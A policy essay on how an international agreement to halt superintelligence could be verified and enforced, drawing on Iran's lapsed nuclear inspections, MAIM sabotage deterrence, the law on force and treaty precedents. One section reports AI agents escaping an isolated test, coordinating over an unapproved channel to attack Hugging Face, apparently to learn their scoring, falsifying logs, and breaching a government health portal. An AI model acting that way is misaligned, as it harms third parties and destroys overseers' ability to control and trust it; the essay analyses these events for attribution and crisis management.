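In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The main limit was on enrichment, which uses centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agreement also capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its number of working centrifuges.

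The percentages are a misleading measure of how much work remains. A state with uranium at 60 per cent has done nearly all the work of reaching 90. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 3.67 per cent leaves about 26 of those 140, to 60 per cent leaves less than one, and to 90 per cent leaves about a ninth of one.

Iran also gave inspectors more access than ordinary safeguards provide. It applied the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that opens more sites and information to the IAEA, and let inspectors into the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. It also followed a rule that requires a government to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one, whereas the older rule lets a government wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The workshop visits showed how many centrifuges Iran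 could have, and the other measures made it harder to prepare a secret place to run them.

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018. The table shows what happened to inspections afterwards. It draws mainly on the IAEA's June 2026 report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

| Date | Event | Effect on inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The United States leaves the 2015 agreement | Extra monitoring continues for nearly three years |
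| February 2021 | Iran ends the extra monitoring | The IAEA loses access to the centrifuge workshops |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | The IAEA withdraws all its inspectors |
| July 2025 | An Iranian law suspends cooperation | Inspectors need a new arrangement to return |
| September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA sign such an arrangement in Cairo; UN sanctions return later that month | Inspectors visit many undamaged sites by November, but no bombed ones |
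| November 2025 | The IAEA's board demands information about the uranium | Iran ends the Cairo arrangement the same day |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | The IAEA stops its work in Iran |
| June 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant | All other declared sites stay closed |

The losses began well before the war. After the 2021 cuts, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that his confidence in the agency's record was declining because Iran would not give inspectors access to their own monitoring equipment, Crisis Group reported. In 2024 Iran was also refusing to readmit several experienced inspectors it had barred, although the agency was still regularly inspecting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow that November, according to the IAEA (2024). By then inspectors still knew how much uranium Iran had, but they no longer knew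 how many centrifuges it had.

### Uranium that inspectors can no longer trace

When the bombing began on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this 60 per cent stock, and the IAEA estimated the other eight from the plants' past operating records. In theory, the 60 per cent stock would be enough for about ten bombs, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

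A year later the IAEA could give no information about the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or whether Iran was making more. These gaps make each other worse, because a state with uncounted centrifuges could enrich the missing uranium at a plant nobody has inspected. Iran has at least one such plant, a new enrichment facility at Isfahan that it told the IAEA about on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing prevented the visit, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*).

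Inspectors call what they lost continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where controlled material or equipment is. They measure a stock once, then use seals, cameras and repeated visits to follow every change to it:

present stock = last verified stock + additions − removals.

After a gap, inspectors can measure the present stock, but they have to take the state's word for what was added or removed. If they return to Iran and find 401 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, instead of the earlier 441, the missing 40 could be buried under rubble, or Iran could have used or hidden it. By the estimate above, 40 kilograms is nearly enough for one bomb. Finding 441 kilograms would be reassuring but not conclusive, since Iran could have secretly made another 40 and hidden the same amount.

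Inspectors could narrow the range by examining operating records, taking samples, testing equipment and questioning staff. But the records would come from the government under suspicion, which could also destroy physical evidence, as North Korea did when it unloaded its reactor. A gap in the record therefore leaves some doubt even if the state has done nothing wrong.

Evidence gathered from outside Iran has not made up for inspectors' lost access. In satellite images, the IAEA saw vehicles regularly passing the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, but it could not tell what they carried. The United States has offered $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi, asked about the reward, said that inspectors with legal access produce the best and most credible information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's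 *غروسي*.

### Did the strikes help?

The case for the strikes is that they delayed Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons. The June 2025 bombing affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material, including three enrichment plants. CNA reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told French radio the bombing was "devastating" and had "considerably" delayed that ability. He added that a country with the necessary knowledge can rebuild.

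The opposing view is that the strikes ended the access outsiders needed to judge Iran's nuclear programme. Before the strikes, the IAEA knew how much near-weapons-grade uranium Iran had and found "no indication" of a systematic programme to build a weapon. Afterwards, it could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted its declared material.

Both readings can be right because the strikes changed two terms of the timing condition. They probably lengthened both Iran's breakout time and the time others would need to detect a breakout. A hypothetical state that needs two months to build a bomb and has inspections every two weeks may be easier to stop than one that needs a year and has none. Good intelligence could reverse that comparison, but outsiders cannot tell how much the American and Israeli intelligence services know. The United States and Israel attacked again after eight months, which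 suggests that they considered the first delay too short, although the second campaign also had other targets.

The strikes only partly explain the lost access. Iran had closed the centrifuge workshops to inspectors four years earlier. Bomb damage does not prevent Iran from reporting what it knows about its own uranium, and inspectors had worked safely at undamaged sites in late 2025. Iran ended the Cairo arrangement in response to a board resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Still, the attacks gave Iran a new security argument for refusing access.

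By November 2026 Iran had hardened that argument. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that inspectors would get no access to the facilities until Iran's conditions were met and the war was permanently over. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he suspected that the IAEA wanted to see the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. An honest damage report would help anyone planning another attack, though the suspicion is also self-serving. Russia and China joined Iran in making full inspections conditional on an end to attacks and threats. The United States, France, Germany and Britain replied that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

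A wider settlement has not restored access either. In June 2026, Grossi expected inspectors to reach the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). Five months later, they had visited only Bushehr.

Iran may follow North Korea out of the treaty. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a study of withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). The head of parliament's national security committee said that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided on it (Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*). If Iran left, its safeguards agreement would no longer require it to account to the IAEA for the missing uranium.

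### The return of UN sanctions

When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in 2015, it included a way to restore them if Iran violated the nuclear agreement. Any of Iran's partners in the agreement could complain of a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions, whereas Russia or China could normally have used a veto to protect Iran from them.

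Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China rejected the result, but the procedure had restored the old resolutions without a majority or the consent of Iran's allies, as its designers intended.

Those resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, but the IAEA cannot verify whether it has. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council again, but by November its inspectors still had no access to the enrichment plants. The bombing and the second war make it impossible to know what the sanctions would have achieved on their own. Still, the case shows that an automatic procedure can impose a penalty without delay but does not ensure that the penalty works.

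### How chips differ from uranium

A gap in the record of chips could do harm much sooner than a gap in the record of uranium. Uranium at 60 per cent must be enriched further and made into a weapon, but a developer can start a forbidden training run as soon as its chips have power and cooling. By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to track Iran's uranium for about 18 months. In that time, about 2,100 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP at the speed assumed in the first section. Just over 20 could pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the MIRI draft.

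Chips are easier than uranium to account for after a gap in inspections. Uranium is a bulk material, so one kilogram can replace another, but a registry lists each chip individually. Returning inspectors could check every chip against the list. If all 50,000 chips registered at a site were still in their racks, inspectors would know that the owner had not permanently removed any.

Returning inspectors would not know what the chips had done in their absence. A model is a file, so the owner could have trained one, copied it to a drive and erased the original. For chips, the lasting damage is to the record of their use. Logs kept by the chips might preserve that record while inspectors are away, if developers could secure the logs against a state.

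Hidden chips wear out, unlike hidden uranium, which stays usable for longer than any government could need it. However, better training methods can make up for the lost computing power.

The largest difference may be in civilian use. Closing a country's data centres would affect hospitals, banks and software companies, while few people would notice the closure of an enrichment plant. A member therefore has more to lose by leaving, but the other members are also more reluctant to impose that loss, especially if their own companies rent the same chips. Iran's one site open to inspectors is a civilian power station, which may mean that states keep cooperating where they need a facility to run normally, though a single site is thin evidence for that.

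### Leaving the MIRI agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would last indefinitely. A party could leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same ground that North Korea invoked. The party would have to give twelve months' notice, as under the Outer Space Treaty. The NPT requires three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

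The draft is much stricter about equipment. Before the year ends, a departing state would have to transfer every chip cluster covered by the agreement and its advanced chipmaking machines to approved parties outside its territory, or permanently disable them. After leaving, it would still be exposed to Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no readily available precedent for terms this demanding. These terms would close the gap that North Korea used, since the departing state would keep neither its equipment nor its protection from the other members.

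But a state has to cooperate for most of a year before it loses its chips. North Korea cut the seals almost three weeks before its withdrawal took effect. A government that wanted to race to AGI would probably do the same, because its declared chips could finish the training run in 12 days. The other parties should therefore treat the expulsion of inspectors as the start of the emergency, whatever the withdrawal's legal status. The draft allows this, since Protective Actions require only credible evidence of a violation.

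The withdrawal terms are also least credible for the founding members. The United States, the most powerful party to the 2015 agreement, was the first to leave it, and Iran could do little in response except reduce its own compliance. If the United States left an AGI agreement, the agreement would require it to disable or give up one of its most valuable industries, and only China would be strong enough to insist. A Chinese withdrawal would likewise leave only the United States able to insist. The Executive Council could do little in either case, since the departing state would make up half of it.

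Extending the notice period from twelve months to two years would do nothing against a government that ignores it. Notice is more useful when a government is undecided or wants to bargain. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal before the three months were over, and a longer period gives leaders, courts or a new government more opportunities to change course. But if leaving openly means two years of inspections followed by the loss of every chip, a government may decide to stay in the agreement and cheat. Twelve months is already about ten times the 35 days that the other parties need to choose and carry out a response in the first section's example. Making sure that inspectors stay for the whole notice period would help more than lengthening it.

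Scher and colleagues mention that parties could put important AI infrastructure in other countries, and the hosts could seize or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. A breakout would then take longer even if the owner refused to cooperate. To keep a sudden run of 10^26 FLOP from finishing within the 35 days, a state could have at most about 33,000 H100-equivalents at home. If better methods cut the compute needed to a tenth, the limit would be about 3,300.

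The United States and China would therefore have to send nearly all their chips abroad, and neither is likely to agree. The host country would gain power over both, and a war could cut the owners off from their chips or bring an enemy army to the site. The arrangement looks more practical for new chips bought by smaller members, which already rent much of their computing power from abroad. It would also suit a shared facility that no single member could take over.

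The draft's commentary suggests remote kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. It also suggests locks that stop a chip unless several parties keep renewing its licence. The locks are better suited to a sudden withdrawal, because the other parties only have to stop renewing. The licence must expire before the forbidden training run is finished, which means in less than 12 days for 100,000 H100-equivalents and little more than one day for a million.

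With licences that short, a technical fault or a broken connection could stop hospitals' computers, and each government would fear that its rival would withhold renewals during an unrelated crisis. A departing state would also still have the chips and could try to remove the locks. Scher and colleagues think that methods for locking chips are available or need only "a little technological investment". That seems optimistic, given how hard it is to protect the secrets inside a chip from a government that owns it. Existing chips don't have these locks. Even an imperfect lock could help if breaking it took longer than the 35 days the other states need to respond.

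The procedure used to restore sanctions on Iran would address a weakness in the draft, which lets either founding member block sanctions against itself. After a complaint, agreed penalties would take effect unless both founding members voted to prevent them. The parties would have to list the penalties in advance because an AGI agreement, unlike the one with Iran, would have no earlier sanctions to restore.

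The thirty days allowed in Iran's case would be too long for a state that could finish in 12 days, and most sanctions take months or years to do damage. The quickest useful penalty would be to immediately stop deliveries of chips, memory and spare parts. This would not disable the chips a violator already had, but it would limit how much more the violator could do.

Automatic penalties also give the accuser great power. One government could start the procedure on a false or exaggerated claim, and the accused would need its rival's consent to stop it. The parties could reduce that risk by making penalties automatic only for facts that are hard to dispute, such as the expulsion of inspectors or the removal of seals, and leaving contested evidence to the council. The penalties should also end automatically when inspectors regain access, so the accused state has a reason to let them back in.

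## Sabotage and force against a violator, and the risk of blaming the wrong party

If a violator refuses to switch off its chips, other governments can end the training run only by sabotaging it or attacking the data centre. The MIRI draft permits both as Protective Actions, and some strategists expect rival powers to use them even without a treaty. Before acting, a government has to know what the project is doing and who is responsible for it. Two incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems show how hard this can be to establish.

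### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence by sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. If each leading power expects this, a bid for dominance is no longer attractive. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

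Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. The state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the data centre only if those failed.

Critics soon questioned nearly every part of this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered several of them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his centre funds.

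Some critics doubt that states would act at all. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so neither may be able to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could become a large one once AI systems do the research. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, also think governments may lack the foresight to take aggressive measures. The reply is that intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. That is probably true, but a leader must still be willing to order the attack.

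### Seeing the project and agreeing on a red line

A state cannot threaten a project it does not know about. Hendrycks and Khoja think the leading projects are easy to find, because they need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They add that most laboratories protect their information badly. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, fears that states would see too little of each other's work and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, warn that poor intelligence could prompt a premature attack.

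Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, which would exist without MAIM. This is a fair answer if the alternative is a race without rules, but it does not make the projects easier to see. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design a better AI. The proposal therefore includes inspections, partly carried out by AI, which would face the same conflict over secrets as treaty inspections.

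The attacker and its target also need a shared idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems do entirely by themselves. Abecassis objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that if the time proves shorter, inspections would let states agree on an earlier red line.

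Recursion is also hard to recognise from outside. A measure such as the share of research that Anthropic's Claude models lead has no obvious threshold at which a rival should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can work even if it is vague. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that laws use words like "reasonable" without defining them.

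The comparisons with the power grid and with law are both inconclusive. Perhaps no state has wanted to take down the grid, and if one did, everybody would notice the blackout. Vague words work in law because a court decides what they mean after hearing both sides, but rival governments would each interpret the red line for themselves, with incomplete evidence about what the other was doing.

### Stopping the project without starting a war

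Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that states could disrupt a leading AI project today. Besides attacking its data centres, powerful states could block its supply of chips for months or years. It is less clear whether this would deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage.

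The deterrence formula from the discussion of Mythos Preview shows how serious this objection is. Under that formula, the chance of being stopped must exceed G/(G + L), where G is the violator's gain from success and L is here the extra loss from being sabotaged, compared with giving up voluntarily. If L is a tenth of G, the others need a 91 per cent chance of stopping the violator. If L is zero, even a 99 per cent chance is not enough.

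Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that ignores it. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but most come from delaying the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, likewise finds it implausible that sabotage would halt AI progress permanently.

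Sabotage also works best before training ends, because a finished model is easy to copy. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that represents only its author's views, points out that sabotage assumes there is a stage of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent a system smarter than humans.

The requirement that the response stay limited is the most dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers made their projects resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be very unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But leaving a laboratory vulnerable to a rival's cyberattacks also makes it easier to steal from.

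A gradual response takes time. If a state takes four steps of increasing severity and waits two weeks after each to see whether its rival backs down, it would reach the fourth step after six weeks. That might be soon enough if recursive self-improvement takes a year, but not if it takes three weeks. A government that feared the shorter time would want to start with the most destructive step.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less encouraging than they suggest, because the strikes on Iran also led to inspectors losing access to the enrichment plants.

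### A coalition that controls the chips

An agreement would give its members gentler ways than sabotage or force to stop a state that refused to join. MIRI argues that a coalition holding the world's advanced chips, chip plants and cloud services could restrain outsiders mainly by denying them hardware. Members would not sell outsiders chips or chipmaking machines, and inspectors would make sure that no outsider used members' data centres for forbidden work. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out.

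The coalition would also try to make joining worthwhile. Members could use its computing clusters for harmless applications, and richer members would share the costs of monitoring. Outsiders would face bans on selling their AI services to members, and eventually sanctions. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. If a state still came close to superintelligence, the coalition could disrupt its project by cyberattack, then seize or disable the hardware.

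MIRI's argument works best for a small state without nuclear weapons. Such a state could not make its own chips, and it would depend on trade with coalition members. It might still have enough money to buy chips, because 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million at the 2025 price, which a small oil exporter could afford. But it would need smugglers to get them. Ten thousand chips are only 1.5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China, so export controls would have to work much better than they do now. They probably would if China helped to enforce them.

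The small state's position improves over time if training keeps getting more efficient, because it would need fewer chips each year. MIRI expects that a state with little computing power would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. That is plausible if the state has to invent better methods itself, but less so if researchers bring them from abroad.

Denying chips would still work against a nuclear-armed country like North Korea, but seizing or bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war. MIRI cites North Korea as a good example of how the world deals with a country that pursues dangerous technology, because most other countries imposed crippling sanctions on it. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The case is evidence that a coalition can punish defiance without preventing it, which is not enough if one successful AGI project could kill everyone.

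A coalition does have an advantage over MAIM in this case. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Coalition members would have stopped building superintelligence, so Russia would have less reason to fear them. But Russia would have to believe that they had stopped, and the members would need to share some of their inspection results with outsiders to convince it.

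The argument fails if either the United States or China stays out, and MIRI largely accepts this by treating both as essential members. If China stayed out, it would already have far more chips than a forbidden training run needs. Without the United States, the coalition would lose Nvidia, and the Netherlands and Taiwan would have to enforce export controls against a country they rely on for their defence.

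MIRI also acknowledges that members with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted that an outsider could be stopped. MAIM was designed for that situation. A coalition could therefore handle most weaker states without force, but relations between the two strongest powers would still depend on the threat of sabotage.

### What the law on force permits

The UN Charter prohibits both using force against another state and threatening to use it. This is a problem for MAIM even before any attack, because deterrence depends on threats. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal if using that force would be illegal.

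The UN Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on the use of force. Under the first, the Security Council can authorise force when it finds a threat to international peace. It has wide discretion over what counts as a threat, so a dangerous AI project could qualify. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The United States and China could therefore block any use of force against themselves, though the Council could still act against a small state that none of the five protected.

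The other exception is self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, while others read the Charter's words literally. Few accept a strike against a danger that is still developing. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

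Lawyers could argue that AI falls on either side of this line. A state might say that the last weeks of a training run are its final chance to defend itself, because nobody could resist the finished system. Its opponents would answer that a capability is not an attack and that the owner may have no hostile plans. Self-defence normally presupposes an attacker, so the law fits especially poorly with the danger that concerns MIRI, in which developers lose control of their system and cause harm by accident.

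Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war. They reject the criticism by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", and they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Norms may well change, but a state that attacked first would be asking others to accept a rule that did not yet exist. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Koh and Walton call for lawyers to start work urgently on international rules for AI.

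The law on cyber sabotage is less settled. Most governments would treat a cyber operation that physically wrecks a data centre as a use of force, but they disagree about one that only corrupts a training run. France says a cyber operation can count as force even without physical effects, while other governments put more weight on physical damage. France and several others also say there is a separate rule protecting sovereignty, but Britain denies that entering another country's networks violates any such rule.

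A state may also respond to a treaty violation with countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make the violator comply. They must be proportionate and not involve force. If the accused state turns out to be innocent, the state that took countermeasures has itself broken the law.

Parties to the MIRI draft would consent to Protective Actions in advance. Consent can make a foreign military operation lawful, and the African Union's founding treaty already gives the union a right to intervene in member states to stop genocide and similar crimes. Lawyers dispute whether advance consent remains valid if the government in power at the time of the operation objects. The UN Charter also overrides any conflicting treaty, and states that never joined the agreement would not have given this consent.

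### Two attacks that nobody ordered

All these rules depend on governments knowing who did what. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers, although no government or company had ordered the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

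OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to attack computer systems and believed it had isolated them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

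In the other case, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government received notice 84 days after the access.

The delays in the two cases measure different things. In the Hugging Face case, finding the likely source took nine days from the start of the attack. In the Medicare case, the news took 84 days to reach the government concerned. Either delay would matter under an AGI agreement. In the first section's example, the other parties need 62 days from their first suspicion to stop a training run. If they became suspicious only on day 84, they would stop the run on day 146, one day before the violator would have finished it.

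Nine days is quick, but OpenAI was searching its own records. A foreign government would have seen only the attack and whatever traces the agents had left, some of them false. To blame the right party, it would have to trace the machines, find out whose model was running on them, and establish whether a state was responsible. Technical evidence can help with the first two steps. But a company's actions generally count as a state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them, so the last step depends on what officials knew and ordered.

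### How an accident could look like an attack

Suppose that, while an agreement is in force, an American company's AI agents break out of a test and enter a Chinese data centre. China's security services find falsified logs and hundreds of programs working together. They trace the traffic to the company, which also works for the US government. They could see this as espionage, or as the start of a campaign to sabotage Chinese AI. They might also conclude that the company had secretly built a system more capable than the agreement allows.

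A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much depends on what analysts expect from an accident. Before seeing the logs, they put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 per cent. They expect falsified logs in 80 per cent of deliberate attacks but only 5 per cent of accidents. Finding them raises the chance of a deliberate attack to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80 per cent.

If escaped agents actually falsify logs in 40 per cent of accidents, the correct figure is 33 per cent. Concealment was good evidence of human intent before the Hugging Face attack, but it is now weaker evidence, and there are too few cases to say how much weaker.

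MAIM would make such mistakes more likely, because each side would expect covert sabotage from the other. Hendrycks and Khoja say their approach doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage deters a state even if it cannot tell who the saboteur was. This is true of deterrence, but they also want early, limited sabotage to communicate a state's growing discomfort, and it cannot do that if the victim doesn't know who is behind it. The victim might blame the wrong rival or mistake a technical fault for an attack. A third country could also stage an attack to set the two powers against each other.

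The fear of superintelligence also lowers the standard of proof. Let p be the probability that a suspected project is a real violation, V the harm prevented by stopping a real one, and W the harm done by attacking an innocent party. A government that compares only these harms would attack if

pV > (1 − p)W,

which means whenever p exceeds W/(V + W). If V is nine times W, it would attack on a suspicion of just over 10 per cent, and nearly nine in ten attacks made on so weak a suspicion would hit an innocent party. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would set V higher still. The threat of nuclear retaliation raises W, so a government following this reasoning would need more evidence against a nuclear power than against a weak state.

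International law sets a higher standard of proof than the MIRI draft, which requires only credible evidence. The United States gave the firing of a missile as one of its reasons for attacking Iranian oil platforms. In a 2003 case over those attacks, the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran had fired the missile, and found the evidence insufficient. Under the MIRI draft, if the target was innocent, the council's review would come too late to prevent the harm.

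States could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident. Now that agents have escaped from a test, a government that orders an attack can claim that its own agents escaped. Other states could check this claim only with records from inside the laboratory.

### The US-China incident channel

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could help prevent such mistakes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released after the September summit, announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both this statement and the one from China's State Council, which is almost identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". Neither passage gives a starting date.

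The channel grew out of economic diplomacy. The two countries had held their first AI dialogue that month as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. On 10 November Bessent again said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Shenzhen summit nine days later brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

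Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare breach had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

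A low threshold for reporting incidents would produce many trivial alerts, which governments might start to ignore. A high threshold would exclude incidents that do little damage but look like espionage, the ones a rival is most likely to misread. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Their task was easier because a possible detonation is a much clearer trigger than unusual behaviour by a computer program.

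A government also cannot report an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo says that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need its own technical staff. The Medicare case shows why the reporting requirement matters. If an American company took 84 days to tell anyone about a breach in China, the channel would carry no warning in that time, and the Chinese government might find the intrusion and reach its own conclusion first.

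Political tension could close the AI channel between the US and China when they most need it. The two countries have had a forum for preventing military accidents at sea and in the air since 1998. Its meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. An agreement to keep the AI channel open during other disputes would be worth having, though either government could still refuse to answer.

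Even a working channel could not establish that a message was true, because a government would say that the agents had escaped and that it was shutting them down whether it was innocent or guilty. The message would help only if the other side could check some of it, for instance by watching the attack stop at the promised time. The sender could also provide identifying details of the agents to match against traces on the victim's machines. A match would show that the sender controlled the agents or knew about them, but not whether anyone had ordered the attack.

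Outsiders would need the laboratory's records for that. The two governments could agree in advance that companies must keep logs where the agents cannot alter them, and that a small group of investigators acceptable to both sides may examine those logs. The investigators would have to work faster than METR did in the Hugging Face case. METR published its findings on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, even though OpenAI had already identified its agents. In the first section's example, governments take only 35 days to choose a response and carry it out.

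## How the chemical weapons and ozone treaties responded to evasion

Sabotage and force are last resorts, and most treaties deal with evasion by other means. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer, have both met serious evasion and are still in force. Someone used a poison that was missing from the CWC's lists, and companies secretly made a gas whose production every member of the Montreal Protocol had agreed to end.

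### A ban by purpose and lists of chemicals

The Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds only types and amounts that fit that purpose. This rule, the general-purpose criterion, covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, as well as chlorine, which waterworks need. Investigators reported the use of chlorine as a weapon in Douma, Syria, in April 2018.

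Because inspectors cannot observe intentions, the Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic known warfare agents and the key ingredients used in the last step of making them. Members must declare facilities that make these chemicals and open them to inspection. Using an unlisted poison as a weapon is just as illegal, but most of the routine checks do not cover unlisted chemicals.

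The lists took effect in April 1997 and did not change for 23 years. Published accounts had long alleged that Soviet scientists had studied a group of nerve agents, known as Novichoks, that were more toxic than the listed ones (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

### From Salisbury to a longer list

On 4 March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The same agent later killed a woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention, that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either by design or because it had lost control of its materials, which Russia denied. At Britain's request, an OPCW team took its own samples, and by 12 April, 39 days after the attack, independent laboratories had confirmed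 Britain's identification of the chemical.

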